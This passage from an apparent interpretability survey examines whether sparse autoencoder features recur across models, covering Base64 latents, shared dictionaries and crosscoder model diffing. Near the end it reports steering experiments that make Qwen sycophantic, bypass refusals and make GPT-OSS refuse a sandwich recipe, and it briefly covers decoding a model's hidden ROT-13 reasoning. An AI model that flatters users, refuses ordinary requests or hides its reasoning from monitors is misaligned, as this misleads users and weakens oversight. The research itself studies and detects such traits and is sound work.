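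Their uniqueness theorem compares the atoms with every other dictionary that satisfies the same kind of condition and describes all the activations exactly. If the texts cover every combination of K atoms, in sufficiently varied amounts, no other such dictionary can use fewer than K directions per text. One with fewer than M directions in total must use at least 2K of them for some texts, and one with the same M and K is the same dictionary in a different order.

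Peng and colleagues explain the idea with an analogy to vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a pavement every day might coin one word for the pair. But to describe a tree on its own, that person would need the joint word plus another for "no pavement", so coining the joint word would save nothing.

Real SAEs have fewer latents than M, probably by a wide margin, and they only approximate the activations. The "recovery principle" covers this case. Let p_1, p_2 and so on be the shares of texts in which each atom is active, from the most common atom to the rarest. Take an SAE with m latents that allows K of them to be active, and whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Provided that no atom nearly always appears with another, the SAE recovers every atom i for which

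p_i ≥ C(p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + … + p_M)

where C depends on how close a match one demands, but not on m or M. Common atoms come first, and a larger SAE recovers more of them.

The guarantee is weak. If p_i falls off as 1/i², the sum in brackets is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the condition holds for about the √(m/C) most common atoms. With 10,000 latents and C = 1, that is 100 atoms, or 1% of the dictionary. SAEs recovered far more in simulations, and Peng and colleagues say a stronger theorem should be possible.

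This principle leads to three predictions. Many latents in a small SAE should have matches in every larger one. SAEs trained on different texts should share latents for the atoms that are common in both sets of texts. Because a version of the principle also holds for hierarchies, a large enough SAE should represent both a broad feature and its narrower subtypes, even if feature splitting removed the broad latent at intermediate sizes.

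Peng and colleagues tested these on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the latents for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match above 0.7 in all five larger sizes. When they matched latents by activation correlation instead, 60% and 66% did.

To test the second prediction, they trained SAEs on five different collections of text, and 26–59% of latents matched between pairs. As a baseline they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of PCA directions matched, and usually about 1% did, so not every method would find this much overlap in similar data. PCA is a weak baseline, however, because its directions must all be at right angles, and slight changes in the data can rotate those that explain similar amounts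 of variance.

For the third prediction, Peng and colleagues looked for latents that identify the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the classification of species. Average performance at every level of each hierarchy was best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. On Gemini, the latent for words starting with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew and then recovered, as predicted. But the dip vanished when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest ones. An overly tight limit on active latents may therefore cause much of the splitting.

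That suggests a way to reconcile the theory with Leask's results. Leask's GPT-2 SAEs had between 35 and 44 active latents per token at every size, from 768 latents to 98,304. If the true K is higher, the theory would predict mixtures like the Einstein latent. Peng and colleagues call these mixtures molecules. But allowing more active latents isn't enough by itself. At a fixed dictionary size, it made latents less reproducible in experiments by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues. The number of active latents would have to grow with the dictionary, and the right rate is unknown.

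The theory also fits the instability between seeds. If common atoms are easy to recover and rare ones are not, larger dictionaries should contain more atoms that are not recovered reliably. When Peng and colleagues retrained their Gemini SAEs with new seeds, 92% of latents matched at a size of 512, 87% at 4,096 and 54% at 32,768. The last figure is not far from Paulo and Belrose's 42% for an SAE of the same size. Frequency also predicted which latents persisted. At sizes from 16,384 to 65,536, a persistent latent was more common than a non-persistent one in 80–92% of random pairs.

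Still, nobody has observed the atoms directly, and we would also expect a stable core of common latents if networks had some clear-cut features and many ill-defined ones. Embedding models are also a special case. They turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search, whereas most work on universality concerns the activations inside a model that is predicting the next token. Peng and colleagues call the residual stream the natural next place to test the theory.

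### Networks with random weights

An SAE could also find the same latents twice because they come from the text and not from anything the network learned. As an early check on this, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a one-layer network with shuffled weights. Many of the resulting latents responded to a single token, and automated descriptions scored clearly worse for these latents than for those from the trained network.

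Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that this difference shrinks in larger models. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. They then trained SAEs on the randomized models and had a language model describe 100 latents from each. To score a description, they checked whether a language model could use it to tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones. In the largest model, the scores for random and trained networks overlapped.

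The scores did drop to near chance in a control where every occurrence of a token got a fresh random vector. A random network evidently preserves enough information about the current token for an SAE to find latents that are easy to describe. These latents were simpler than those from trained networks. They tended to be active on one or a few tokens, whereas latents from the later layers of a trained network were active on a wider range. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score for descriptions is not evidence that SAEs have learned something from trained models, but they do not rule out that SAEs do.

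Reproducibility distinguishes a trained network from a random one better than readability does. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, even though the latents' descriptions could still score highly. This is slightly surprising, because a latent for a single token ought to be easy to find again. It may be that each run covered a different selection of tokens, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had 16,384 latents. The stable latents of the trained GPT-2 therefore seem to depend on what it learned. This result comes from one small model, and anyone comparing two networks would do well to run the same control, particularly if many of the matches are latents for single tokens.

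### What a failed match between two models can mean

If a latent from model A has no counterpart in an SAE trained on model B, B may lack the feature. But B may also represent the same information in a region of its activation space that its SAE divides differently, as in the example with three dimensions. Or the feature may be rare in B's training text, and the SAE may have too few latents to include it.

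The first check is to train a second SAE on model A. If only 54% of the first SAE's latents reappear in the second, a 50% match with model B is nearly as good as the method allows, and it would be wrong to conclude that half of A's features are missing from B. Training several SAEs on B and pooling their latents also helps, since a latent absent from one may appear in another.

If B still has no matching latent, researchers can test whether a combination of B's latents predicts when the original latent is active. If it predicts this well, B's activations contain the information, though B may not use it as a unit. If neither B's latents nor its full activations predict it well, the feature is probably absent from B.

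These checks work best for common features. The latents that fail to reappear tend to be rare, although Paulo and Belrose also could not match some frequently active ones. A failed match is therefore the weakest evidence of a real difference when the feature is rare.

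## The Base64 features in detail

Match rates across thousands of latents don't show how hard it can be to interpret a single feature. The best-documented example is a small group of latents for Base64 text that Bricken and colleagues found in their one-layer network. One of these latents has close counterparts in other networks, and another seemed to follow no rule until a team member recognised a short string of characters.

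### How Base64 works

Base64 is a way of writing any data, such as an image or an encryption key, with characters that are safe to put in an email or a web page. Computers store data as bytes, groups of eight bits (zeros and ones). Base64 takes three bytes at a time, splits their 24 bits into four groups of six, and writes each group as one character. Six bits can represent 64 numbers, so Base64 uses 64 characters. The letters A to Z stand for 0 to 25, a to z for 26 to 51, the digits 0 to 9 for 52 to 61, + for 62, and / for 63.

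English text and most computer code use ASCII, a standard that gives each character a number below 128. A space is number 32, which is 00100000 as a byte. Three spaces are therefore

00100000 00100000 00100000

and cutting the same bits into sixes gives

001000 000010 000000 100000

Base64 turns three spaces into the numbers 8, 2, 0 and 32, which it writes as "ICAg". Six spaces become "ICAgICAg". Programmers indent code with runs of spaces, so these strings are common in Base64-encoded code.

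### From one latent to three

In the dictionary with 512 latents, one latent seemed to be active on every token of every Base64 string. It made random-looking fragments more likely to come next, and those fragments would activate it again. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three Base64 latents, which together covered about the same tokens. One was active mainly on letters, one mainly on digits, and the third on some strings but not others. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more Base64 latents.

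Bricken and colleagues explain this feature splitting by noting that all the Base64 features make similar tokens more likely. The network therefore represents them with similar directions, and a small dictionary can cover several of them with one latent with little error. Suppose two features have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.9 (an invented figure). A single direction halfway between them captures (1 + 0.9)/2 = 95% of the squared length of each, compared with 50% if the two were at right angles. An SAE with few latents therefore loses less by merging similar features than unrelated ones, and it can separate the similar ones when it has enough latents.

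The geometry fits this account. When Bricken and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the directions in all three dictionaries, the Base64 latents formed a tight cluster. The three latents' encoder weights were also similar, but less so than their decoder directions, which helps the SAE distinguish the three cases.

The smallest dictionary had a latent for the word "the" in mathematical writing, which made words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. Larger dictionaries had separate latents for "the" in machine learning (followed by "dataset" or "classifier"), in abstract algebra ("quotient", "subgroup") and in field theory ("Lagrangian", "spacetime"). But latents could also merge from one dictionary to the next, so a narrow latent didn't always have a single broad parent.

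### Why the digit latent predicts a non-digit

The letter and digit latents make almost the same tokens more likely, except that the digit latent gives digits much lower weights. This is because the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the network processes it, joins neighbouring digits together. For example, it cuts "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp". So if the current token is a single 8, the next character can't be a digit, even in a random string.

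Ten of the 64 characters are digits, so without this clue the next character of a random string would be a digit about 16% of the time. Ruling out digits lets the network multiply the probability of every other character by 64/54, which reduces its prediction error at that point by ln(64/54), or about 0.17.

In a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, first author Trenton Bricken instead said that the digit latent was active on numbers and "predicted more of those". The published weights indicate the opposite, and co-author Joshua Batson, posting as thebasepoint (2023), described the latent in a thread as suppressing digits. The interview remark seems to be a slip.

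The rule that a digit can't follow a single digit should hold in any text split by this tokenizer, not only in Base64. The digit latent may therefore combine two simpler features, "Base64" and "single digit", like the mixtures Leask found in GPT-2 SAEs. Bricken and colleagues discuss this possibility for latents such as "the" in physics. They accept that the SAE's penalty may favour combined latents, but they think some combinations are real. They argue that a network that represented "the" and physics separately could only add its predictions for each, while a dedicated feature would allow sharper predictions. This argument seems weaker for the digit latent, because adding "Base64 fragments are likely" to "digits are unlikely" gives roughly the right prediction.

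### The latent that looked random

The last of the three Base64 latents took longer to explain. According to Batson's thread, Brian Chen, another member of the team, noticed that the latent was strongly active on "ICAg", the encoding of three spaces. He then decoded the examples that activated it from Base64. All of them were readable text, usually a snippet of code. None of the top examples for the letter and digit latents contained such text.

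The difference matters for prediction because every ASCII character has a number below 128, so its byte begins with a 0 bit. In a group of three bytes, this fixes the 1st, 9th and 17th of the 24 bits. In random data, each of those bits is 0 half the time, so a group fits the pattern with probability (1/2)³ = 1/8, and five groups in a row fit with probability 1/32,768. A network can therefore distinguish encoded ASCII from encoded random data after a few groups.

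The fixed bits also limit which characters can appear at each position in a group of four:

| Position | Fixed bit (of six) | Possible characters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1st | A–Z, a–f |
| 2 | 3rd | A–H, Q–X, g–n, w–z, 0–3 |
| 3 | 5th | A, B, E, F, I, J, M, N and so on, in alternate pairs |
| 4 | none | all 64 |

"ICAg" satisfies all of these limits. Each of the first three positions allows only 32 of the 64 characters. Halving the options reduces the prediction error by ln 2, or about 0.69, so a network that tracks where the groups begin can reduce its total error on every four characters by about 2.08. The reduction is larger for real text, because English and code use some characters far more than others.

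A network that doesn't track the groups can still use overall character frequencies. If all 128 ASCII characters are equally common, capital letters make up 54% of the encoded text, compared with 41% for random data. Digits make up 12%, compared with 16%.

The network could do all of this without decoding anything. It has only one layer, and it may have learned which fragments tend to occur together in encoded text. "Active on Base64 that decodes to ASCII" describes the examples well, but it doesn't show how the network identifies them.

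The description may also be too broad. The examples did not all start at the beginning of a four-character group, so Bricken and colleagues searched each one for the stretch that decoded to the most printable characters. This search makes chance matches more likely, although the other two latents are a useful comparison. If most of the examples were code, the latent might track encoded code, or even just indentation. Researchers could test this directly by encoding ordinary prose, code and random bytes, and comparing the latent's activity on each.

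### How far the Base64 features recur

The evidence of recurrence is much stronger for Base64 in general than for the ASCII latent. The close match (0.85) between Bricken and colleagues' two networks was for the Base64 letter latent, and they reported no match for the digit or ASCII latents.

In the interview, Bricken said that the Base64 latents have "really high cosine similarity across models", though he had not worked on that analysis. The published figure is actually a correlation between activations. Cosine similarity would mean little between two networks whose representations had not been aligned.

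Further evidence comes from earlier one-layer models with a different design, in which members of the same team had found single neurons for Base64, hexadecimal (a code that uses the digits and the letters A to F) and text in capitals. Those models used SoLU, an activation function meant to make each neuron respond to one thing, and had somewhat different training data. The 512-latent dictionary has a latent for each of the three. No single neuron in the ordinary network does the same job. The neuron that best matched the letter latent had a correlation of only 0.18 with it, and also responded to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses.

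This is a stronger kind of universality than two models of the same design trained from different random seeds can show, but the comparison rests on people's descriptions of the neurons and latents, not on a measured correlation. Bricken and colleagues also found the Base64 latent so reliably that they began using it to check whether a dictionary had trained properly. This check is sensible, but if researchers treat dictionaries without the latent as faulty, its recurrence in the rest is weaker evidence of universality.

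Splitting also seems to recur, and not only in SAEs. In larger SoLU models, a neuron for hexadecimal text appeared to split into neurons for individual hexadecimal characters, such as "3". These neurons are part of the models themselves, so dictionary size can't explain the change.

Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues latents, lists one labelled "encoded data/keys" in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much larger model. The latent is active on 0.013% of tokens, and a longer description mentions long runs of Base64-style characters. This is weak evidence of a Base64 feature, since a language model wrote the description and the entry shows no text that activates the latent. The tokens the latent makes more likely, such as "Vision" and "freezes", have no obvious connection to Base64, though in a network this deep that need not count against the label.

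The digit latent is probably less widespread across networks than the ASCII latent because it depends on the tokenizer. A tokenizer that splits every number into single digits would give no clue about the next character, so a network trained with it would have less reason to develop a digit latent. The ASCII latent depends on Base64 itself, which is the same everywhere. We would therefore expect it in any network trained on enough Base64-encoded text, whatever the tokenizer, but this needs testing.

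### Falling back on a broad latent

The team could interpret the ASCII latent because one member knew a lot about Base64. This worried Patel, because interpreting a smarter model's features might require knowledge that no person has.

The case supports only part of that worry. The latent was obscure but not beyond human understanding. People invented both Base64 and ASCII, so somebody was bound to have the knowledge needed to interpret it, and Chen could check his guess with an ordinary decoder. The explanation fitted in a sentence. A feature for an unknown regularity in chemistry would come with no decoder, and we can infer little from the ASCII latent about whether anyone could interpret such a feature.

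Bricken suggested that researchers could raise an alarm when an unfamiliar latent becomes active. They could also use coarse-graining, which means describing the network with fewer, broader latents. Someone who can't explain the three Base64 latents could use the single Base64 latent from the smaller dictionary instead. Bricken and colleagues similarly suggest that a small dictionary could serve as a "summary" of a large model's features.

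The broad latent is a useful summary: it is enough to show whether a network is processing encoded data at all, and it is much easier to check than its narrower successors. But it is active on an encryption key, a compressed image and a page of encoded code, so it can't show whether the string contains a readable message, as the ASCII latent would. It also hides the effect of the digit latent, so a prediction about the next token based on the broad latent would be wrong whenever the current token is a single digit.

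Bricken and colleagues measured some of the loss by replacing the activations of the network's neurons with an SAE's reconstruction. The reconstruction preserved 79% of the neurons' contribution to the predictions with 4,096 latents and 94.5% with 131,072, so a coarse description leaves out detail that the network uses. These figures are averages over all text and don't show how much is missing for a rare kind of text such as Base64.

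Broad latents aren't always easier to interpret, either. Many latents in small dictionaries were active on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. They seemed pointless at first, because the network could learn what usually follows a token without using these neurons. Larger dictionaries had many latents for "P" in different contexts, each with its own effect on the next token, and these narrow latents explained the broad one. Coarse-graining helps when the narrow features share something a person can name, as the Base64 latents do.

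Bricken also proposed using broad latents to start a search. Suppose someone wants to know whether a model represents anthrax. Training a dictionary with a million latents might reveal it, but would take a lot of compute. A dictionary with 2,000 latents takes little compute and might contain a latent for biology. The researcher could then train a finer dictionary only on text that activates the biology latent, and repeat the process on narrower topics until a latent for anthrax appears.

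Bricken's method depends on the narrow feature lying close to a broad latent that the researcher would think to check. Patel doubted that a network's features would be organised intuitively. The evidence partly supports both Bricken and Patel. The Base64 latents cluster as the method requires, but other latents merge as well as split. Leask also found hundreds of latents in a larger GPT-2 dictionary with no close neighbour in the smaller one, and a search that starts from the smaller dictionary could miss them.

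A safer form of coarse-graining would keep the large dictionary, group its latents by direction, and treat each group as one broad feature. This would make the dictionary easier to survey while keeping the ASCII latent available for closer inspection. However, training would take as much compute as for any large dictionary, so this approach would lose the efficiency that makes Bricken's search attractive.

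### Encoded text in current models

The network that Bricken and colleagues studied could recognise Base64 and produce plausible fragments of it. Current models can do far more. In a test in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), a version of Claude decoded 86 of 87 Base64 messages, and versions of GPT and Gemini decoded all 87. Decoding is harder than it may seem because, as the encoding and decoding benchmark *Base64Bench* points out, splitting eight-bit bytes into six-bit pieces makes neighbouring characters depend on each other, and language models have to process text as tokens.

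Familiarity with Base64 probably helps models use it. *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* (2025) compared several encodings on ordinary tasks in experiments with GPT-4, and Base64 gave better results than Base32 and Base58. Base58 is mathematically awkward because 58 is not a power of two, so its characters don't correspond to a fixed number of bits. But Base32 divides bytes into five-bit pieces much as Base64 divides them into six-bit pieces. Base64 most likely did better than Base32 because it is far more common online, which would also explain why a one-layer network had learned several features for it.

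A model that can decode a string may represent the string's meaning as well as its format. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) found evidence of this for other kinds of input using the logit lens, which converts an activation in the middle of a network into the output token it most resembles. When Llama 3 processed Chinese text, arithmetic or code, the logit lens often produced an English word with the corresponding meaning. Editing these shared representations using one type of input predictably changed the output for other types, which suggests that the model uses them.

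*Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) applied the same method to a model that reasons in ROT-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. The tokens read from the model's intermediate layers still resembled English, most clearly around layer 58. The researchers read one token at a time from that layer, dropped the uncertain ones, and could reconstruct much of the reasoning without being given the cipher.

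ROT-13 is much simpler than Base64, since each letter always becomes the same other letter, and a model could handle the two differently. But if the result does extend to Base64, a more capable model's Base64 features could be easier to interpret than the one-layer network's were. Chen needed a decoder to find out what the strings had in common, whereas a model that had already decoded them might have latents for their contents, such as indentation or a line of code, which a programmer would recognise at once.

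## Comparing features between different model families

Models from different developers usually differ in architecture, training data and tokenizer. If such models still share features, those features can't depend much on any one of these choices. But such models are harder to compare, because activation correlation requires both models to process the same tokens, and a word that is one token for one model may be three for another. The first studies avoided this problem by choosing models with a common tokenizer, so their models differed less than two arbitrary models would.

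### Transformers and Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has a different architecture but the same tokenizer and training dataset. Instead of using attention heads, Mamba carries forward a compressed record of the text so far, called its state, and updates it at each token.

The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after every layer of Pythia and Mamba, then ran a million tokens through both models. For each Pythia latent, they found the highest correlation with any latent in any layer of Mamba. For comparison, they matched the Pythia latents in the same way with latents from a Pythia model trained from another seed, and with latents from a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia.

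| Pythia latents matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model with another seed | 0.725 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random SAEs of the same size and sparsity | below 0.2 |

Retraining the SAEs lowers the average best-match score by 0.194, retraining the model lowers it by a further 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.044 more. Most of the mismatch between Pythia and Mamba would therefore appear between two SAEs trained on the same network. Mamba had a small advantage because its 24 layers gave each latent twice as many candidates as Pythia's 12. For more than 60% of individual latents, the best match in Mamba scored within 0.05 of the best match in the other Pythia model.

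Matches also tended to occur at the same relative depth, so a latent in layer 3 of Pythia usually had its counterpart around layer 6 of Mamba. Neurons matched much less closely, averaging 0.291.

The closest matches were mostly latents that respond to a single token. Heap and colleagues found such latents even in networks with random weights, so some of the agreement may come from the text. More complex latents typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two latents can respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it, which lowers their correlation. This makes a shared feature hard to tell from a missing one, so Wang and colleagues could not identify any latent as specific to one architecture.

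They also compared how the two designs carry out induction, the completion of a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Captain Ahab" and later "Captain" again, a language model tends to predict "Ahab". In a transformer, one attention head copies information about "Captain" to the position of "Ahab". At the second "Captain", another head finds that position and copies "Ahab" into the prediction.

To find the equivalent in Mamba, the researchers replaced selected internal values with those from a slightly different text and measured how much the correct token's score fell. It fell most when they replaced the state in layer 17. A convolution in that layer, which mixes each token with the few before it, combines "Captain" with "Ahab", and the model stores the pair in its state until "Captain" appears again.

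But Mamba stores the pair one token after "Ahab". It could store the pair at "Ahab" itself, and Wang and colleagues don't know why it doesn't. They saw the same delay in an early look at another task. Someone who knew only the transformer's circuit would look for the stored pair in the wrong place, so a detailed account of a circuit may need correcting even when the features and the general algorithm carry over.

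### The geometry of matched latents

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) examines whether matched latents are also arranged similarly in different models. If they are, and the direction for "rage" is near "grief" and far from "Tuesday" in one model, the same should be true in the other. The paper compares Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, Gemma 1 2B with Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B, and Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B. Each pair comes from a single family, so the results are more informative about differences in size and version than about differences between developers.

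They paired each latent in one model with its most correlated partner in the other and then filtered the pairs. They dropped latents for punctuation and spaces, pairs whose top five tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. They applied two measures to the decoder directions of the pairs that remained:

- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all the latents in one model, does the same for their partners, and correlates the two lists.
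- Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) keeps the main dimensions of each set and finds the linear combinations that correlate best between the two. It allows one set to be a stretched version of the other, which RSA does not.

The SVCCA score between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired latents at random. The RSA score was only 0.195, though random pairs scored close to zero. A linear map therefore relates the two sets of latents fairly well, but the distances between latents within each set agree only loosely.

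Small groups of related latents often scored well too. In one comparison between the Pythia models, 24 latents for emotions scored 0.83 on SVCCA, against 0.15 for shuffled pairs. But the 21 latents for countries in the two generations of Gemma scored 0.39 against 0.17, and that difference was not statistically significant.

These scores describe a minority of latents, since filtering typically left about 20% of the pairs, and only 7% for Llama. The remaining pairs had to share a keyword, which made them the most likely to agree, and scoring higher than random pairs is an easy test to pass. Lan and colleagues also compared Pythia-70M with a copy with randomized weights and found very little similarity, which suggests that the similarity between trained models reflects something they learned. However, the SAEs in this control had little training. Even when both networks were trained, only 2–4%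 of pairs remained after filtering, compared with 1% when one was randomized.

Similarity was highest in the middle layers, but in retrained networks the neurons and attention heads of the middle layers matched worst. These results could both hold if a middle layer arranges its concepts in much the same way each time but spreads them over different neurons. The filters may also have removed much of what early layers have in common, such as latents for punctuation.

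### One dictionary for several models

Any method that matches separate SAEs is affected by their instability. The alternative is to train a single dictionary on several models, so that each latent has a counterpart in every model from the start. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) does this for vision models. In each batch, one randomly chosen model's encoder produces a code for the input, and every model's decoder is trained to reconstruct that model's activations from the code.

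Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, built a shared dictionary of 32,768 latents for four language models with different tokenizers: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The method has five steps:

1. An aligner cuts the text into short stretches that end at a token boundary in all four models. It takes each model's activation at the last token of each stretch.
2. Each model has its own encoder, which turns the activation into a score for every latent in the shared dictionary.
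3. The system scales each model's list of scores to length one, adds the four lists together, and selects the 128 latents with the highest totals. Half of the time, a single randomly chosen model makes the selection alone.
4. Each model keeps its original scores for the selected latents and sets the others to zero.
5. Each model's decoder rebuilds its activation from its own scores, and then again from each other model's scores after adjusting their overall size.

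Apart from a small term that revives dead latents, training minimizes the errors from the last step:

loss = average error using own scores + average error using other models' scores

The scaling in step 3 keeps the model with the largest activations from dominating the selection. Suppose the system can select only one of three latents, and their scores are (4, 3, 0) for model A and (0, 60, 80) for model B. The raw totals are 4, 63 and 80, so the system would select the third latent, which A doesn't use. Scaling each model's scores to length one gives (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The totals become 0.8, 1.2 and 0.8, so the system selects the second latent, which both models use. When Ognev and colleagues left out the scaling, Gemma supplied 93% of the total.

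The solo selections in step 3 let the dictionary work with one model at a time. Used this way, SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for four separate SAEs and 76.0% for a universal SAE trained on the same data. When the researchers put the reconstructions back into the models, next-token prediction was nearly as good as with separate SAEs.

The latents also activated similarly across the models. The median latent had a cross-model activation correlation of 0.785, and correlations were 1.8 times as high as for separate SAEs matched after training. When each model selected its own 128 latents for a token, about 59 of them were the same in all four models.

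Descriptions also carried over between models, but only for a minority of latents. About 17% had a description that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for identifying the latent in at least one model, and these descriptions averaged 0.85 across all four models. The latents' effects on the output agreed less well, with scores for these effects having an average correlation of 0.48 between models.

### Why joint training can't settle the question

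SharedSAE's training rewards much of the agreement that Ognev and colleagues then measure. They acknowledge that it directly optimizes two of their three criteria for sharing, namely that the models select the same latents and that the latents' activity correlates. It doesn't directly optimize the third, that the latents mean the same thing in each model.

One of their experiments shows how much the training objective matters. In an earlier version of the system, they removed from the loss the errors based on other models' scores. The median correlation fell from 0.874 to 0.698, and the number of top-50 positions that a typical latent shared across the models fell from 20 to 10. Yet each model's own reconstruction was almost as good as before. Dictionaries with much more or much less agreement between models can therefore reconstruct the same activations almost equally well, so the extra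 agreement comes from the loss.

An encoder can also make two models look more alike than they are. Suppose model A has a single direction for French recipes, while model B has one direction for French and another for recipes. Both of B's features have strength 1 when present and 0 otherwise. B's encoder can compute

ReLU(French + recipe − 1)

which is 1 for a French recipe and 0 for any other text. The shared latent now has a perfect correlation between A and B, although B has no separate feature for French recipes. All it shows is that both models hold the information in a form that is easy to extract.

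Joint training can't extract information that a model lacks, so a poor result would have counted against universality. SharedSAE's good result shows that a common vocabulary can describe these four models with little loss, but not that any of them uses that vocabulary internally.

Better evidence comes from tests that the training did not optimize for. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) ran such a test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. They used a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained on the activations of both models at once. Each shared latent in the crosscoder has one direction in Llama and one in Qwen. Using a separate method, they had already found a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, or prone to flattering the user. They selected the shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it and combined those latents'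 Qwen directions, weighting each by that similarity. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way.

The original direction's highest cosine similarity with any of the crosscoder's latents was 0.38, so it was not simply one of them. Training rewarded only accurate reconstruction, not the transfer of behaviour. This is good evidence that the two models share something they both use, though the evidence concerns a broad trait rather than a single narrow feature.

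### Attaching a new model

Another way to reduce the circularity is to freeze the dictionary and then attach a model that had no part in its training. Ognev and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-2B, where three of every four blocks use a different form of attention from an ordinary transformer's. They trained only the new model's encoder and decoder. The frozen dictionary reconstructed the new model's activations 97% as well as a dedicated SAE.

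The dictionary could not adapt to Qwen3.5, so its latents must suit more than the original four models. But the new encoder trained on the latents the original models had selected, so its agreement with those models is not independent evidence.

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, aligned the models in a separate step before training the SAE. They trained linear adapters to map four models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B) into a shared space, so that the same text would land in nearly the same place whichever model had processed it. They then trained one SAE on that space, with 32,768 latents and 32 active at a time. After the shared space was fixed, they added a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, through its own adapter, and never trained the SAE on its activations.

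They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of latents active in both models divided by the number active in either. If two models each have 32 active latents and 24 are the same, the index is 24/40 = 0.6. Each pair of the original four models had an index between 0.59 and 0.61, and OLMo's index with each of the four was in the same range. The index expected by chance is about 0.001.

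OLMo does no worse than the models the SAE was trained on, mostly because of how its adapter was trained. Kim and colleagues trained the adapter to map OLMo's activations for each text to the average position that the other four models gave that text. If the adapter succeeds, the SAE receives nearly the same input from OLMo as from the others, so it must produce similar latents. The experiment therefore mainly shows that a linear adapter can translate OLMo's activations on new text.

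In another test, they translated an activation from one model and inserted it into the upper layers of another. In 72–88% of cases, the receiving model then predicted the same next token as it would have on its own. That was at least 7.5 percentage points more often than the two models agreed when each ran separately. The translation evidently preserves information that the second model can use, although the receiving model kept its own activations for all the earlier tokens.

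The screening before these experiments may be more informative about universality than the overlap itself. Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activations of each of nine candidate models to those of Llama-3.2-3B, then tested how often they could use the mapped activation to identify the right text among 4,096 options. Four candidates succeeded at least 98.6% of the time, and the other five at most 4.7%. The failures included Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B, and the same five failed when Qwen replaced Llama as the reference. The experiments used only the four that passed, so the results apply to models already known to be compatible.

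A failed map doesn't prove that a model has different features. Gemma-3-1B, a smaller relative of one of the failures, worked well in SharedSAE. Some models produce a few enormous activation values, which can dominate a linear fit. Ognev and colleagues note that their models had none at the layer they used. Trying to map the five rejected models to one another would show whether they form a second compatible group or are each different from the others.

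### Searching for differences

Jiralerspong and Bricken mainly aimed to find features that only one of two models has. This is called model diffing, by analogy with the tools that list changes between two versions of a program. It could reveal behaviour in a new model that nobody had thought to test for. Besides Llama and Qwen, they compared GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

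In a standard crosscoder, researchers look for exclusive latents by comparing the lengths of each latent's two directions:

R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

Here d_A is the latent's direction in model A and d_B its direction in model B. If their lengths are 3 and 1, R is 0.75. An R of 1 means the latent helps to reconstruct only A, and 0.5 means its directions are equally long in both models. Training favours shared latents, because a latent that helps to reconstruct both models usually reduces the total error more than one that helps with only one of them. Even the 500 latents most biased towards Llama had an average R of 0.89.

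Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore designed the dedicated feature crosscoder, which reserves some latents for A, some for B, and shares the rest. A latent reserved for A has no direction in B, so training does not adjust it to be useful to B. They tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model. It found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but it usually produced more false positives too. They consider this a good trade for safety work, where missing a difference is worse than checking one that doesn't matter.

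For the real models, they trained crosscoders with exclusive partitions of 5% on 100 million pairs of activations. A language model described the latents, and the researchers used the descriptions to select ones that might be concerning. They then tested these by steering, which means adding or subtracting a latent's direction in the activations while the model writes.

| Model | Exclusive latent | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
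|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | A more truthful answer about Tiananmen Square, which the model normally refuses to discuss |
| Llama 3.1 8B | American exceptionalism | Claims of American superiority | No interpretable effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refusal to give a sandwich recipe | Attempts to reproduce protected text, mostly inaccurate |
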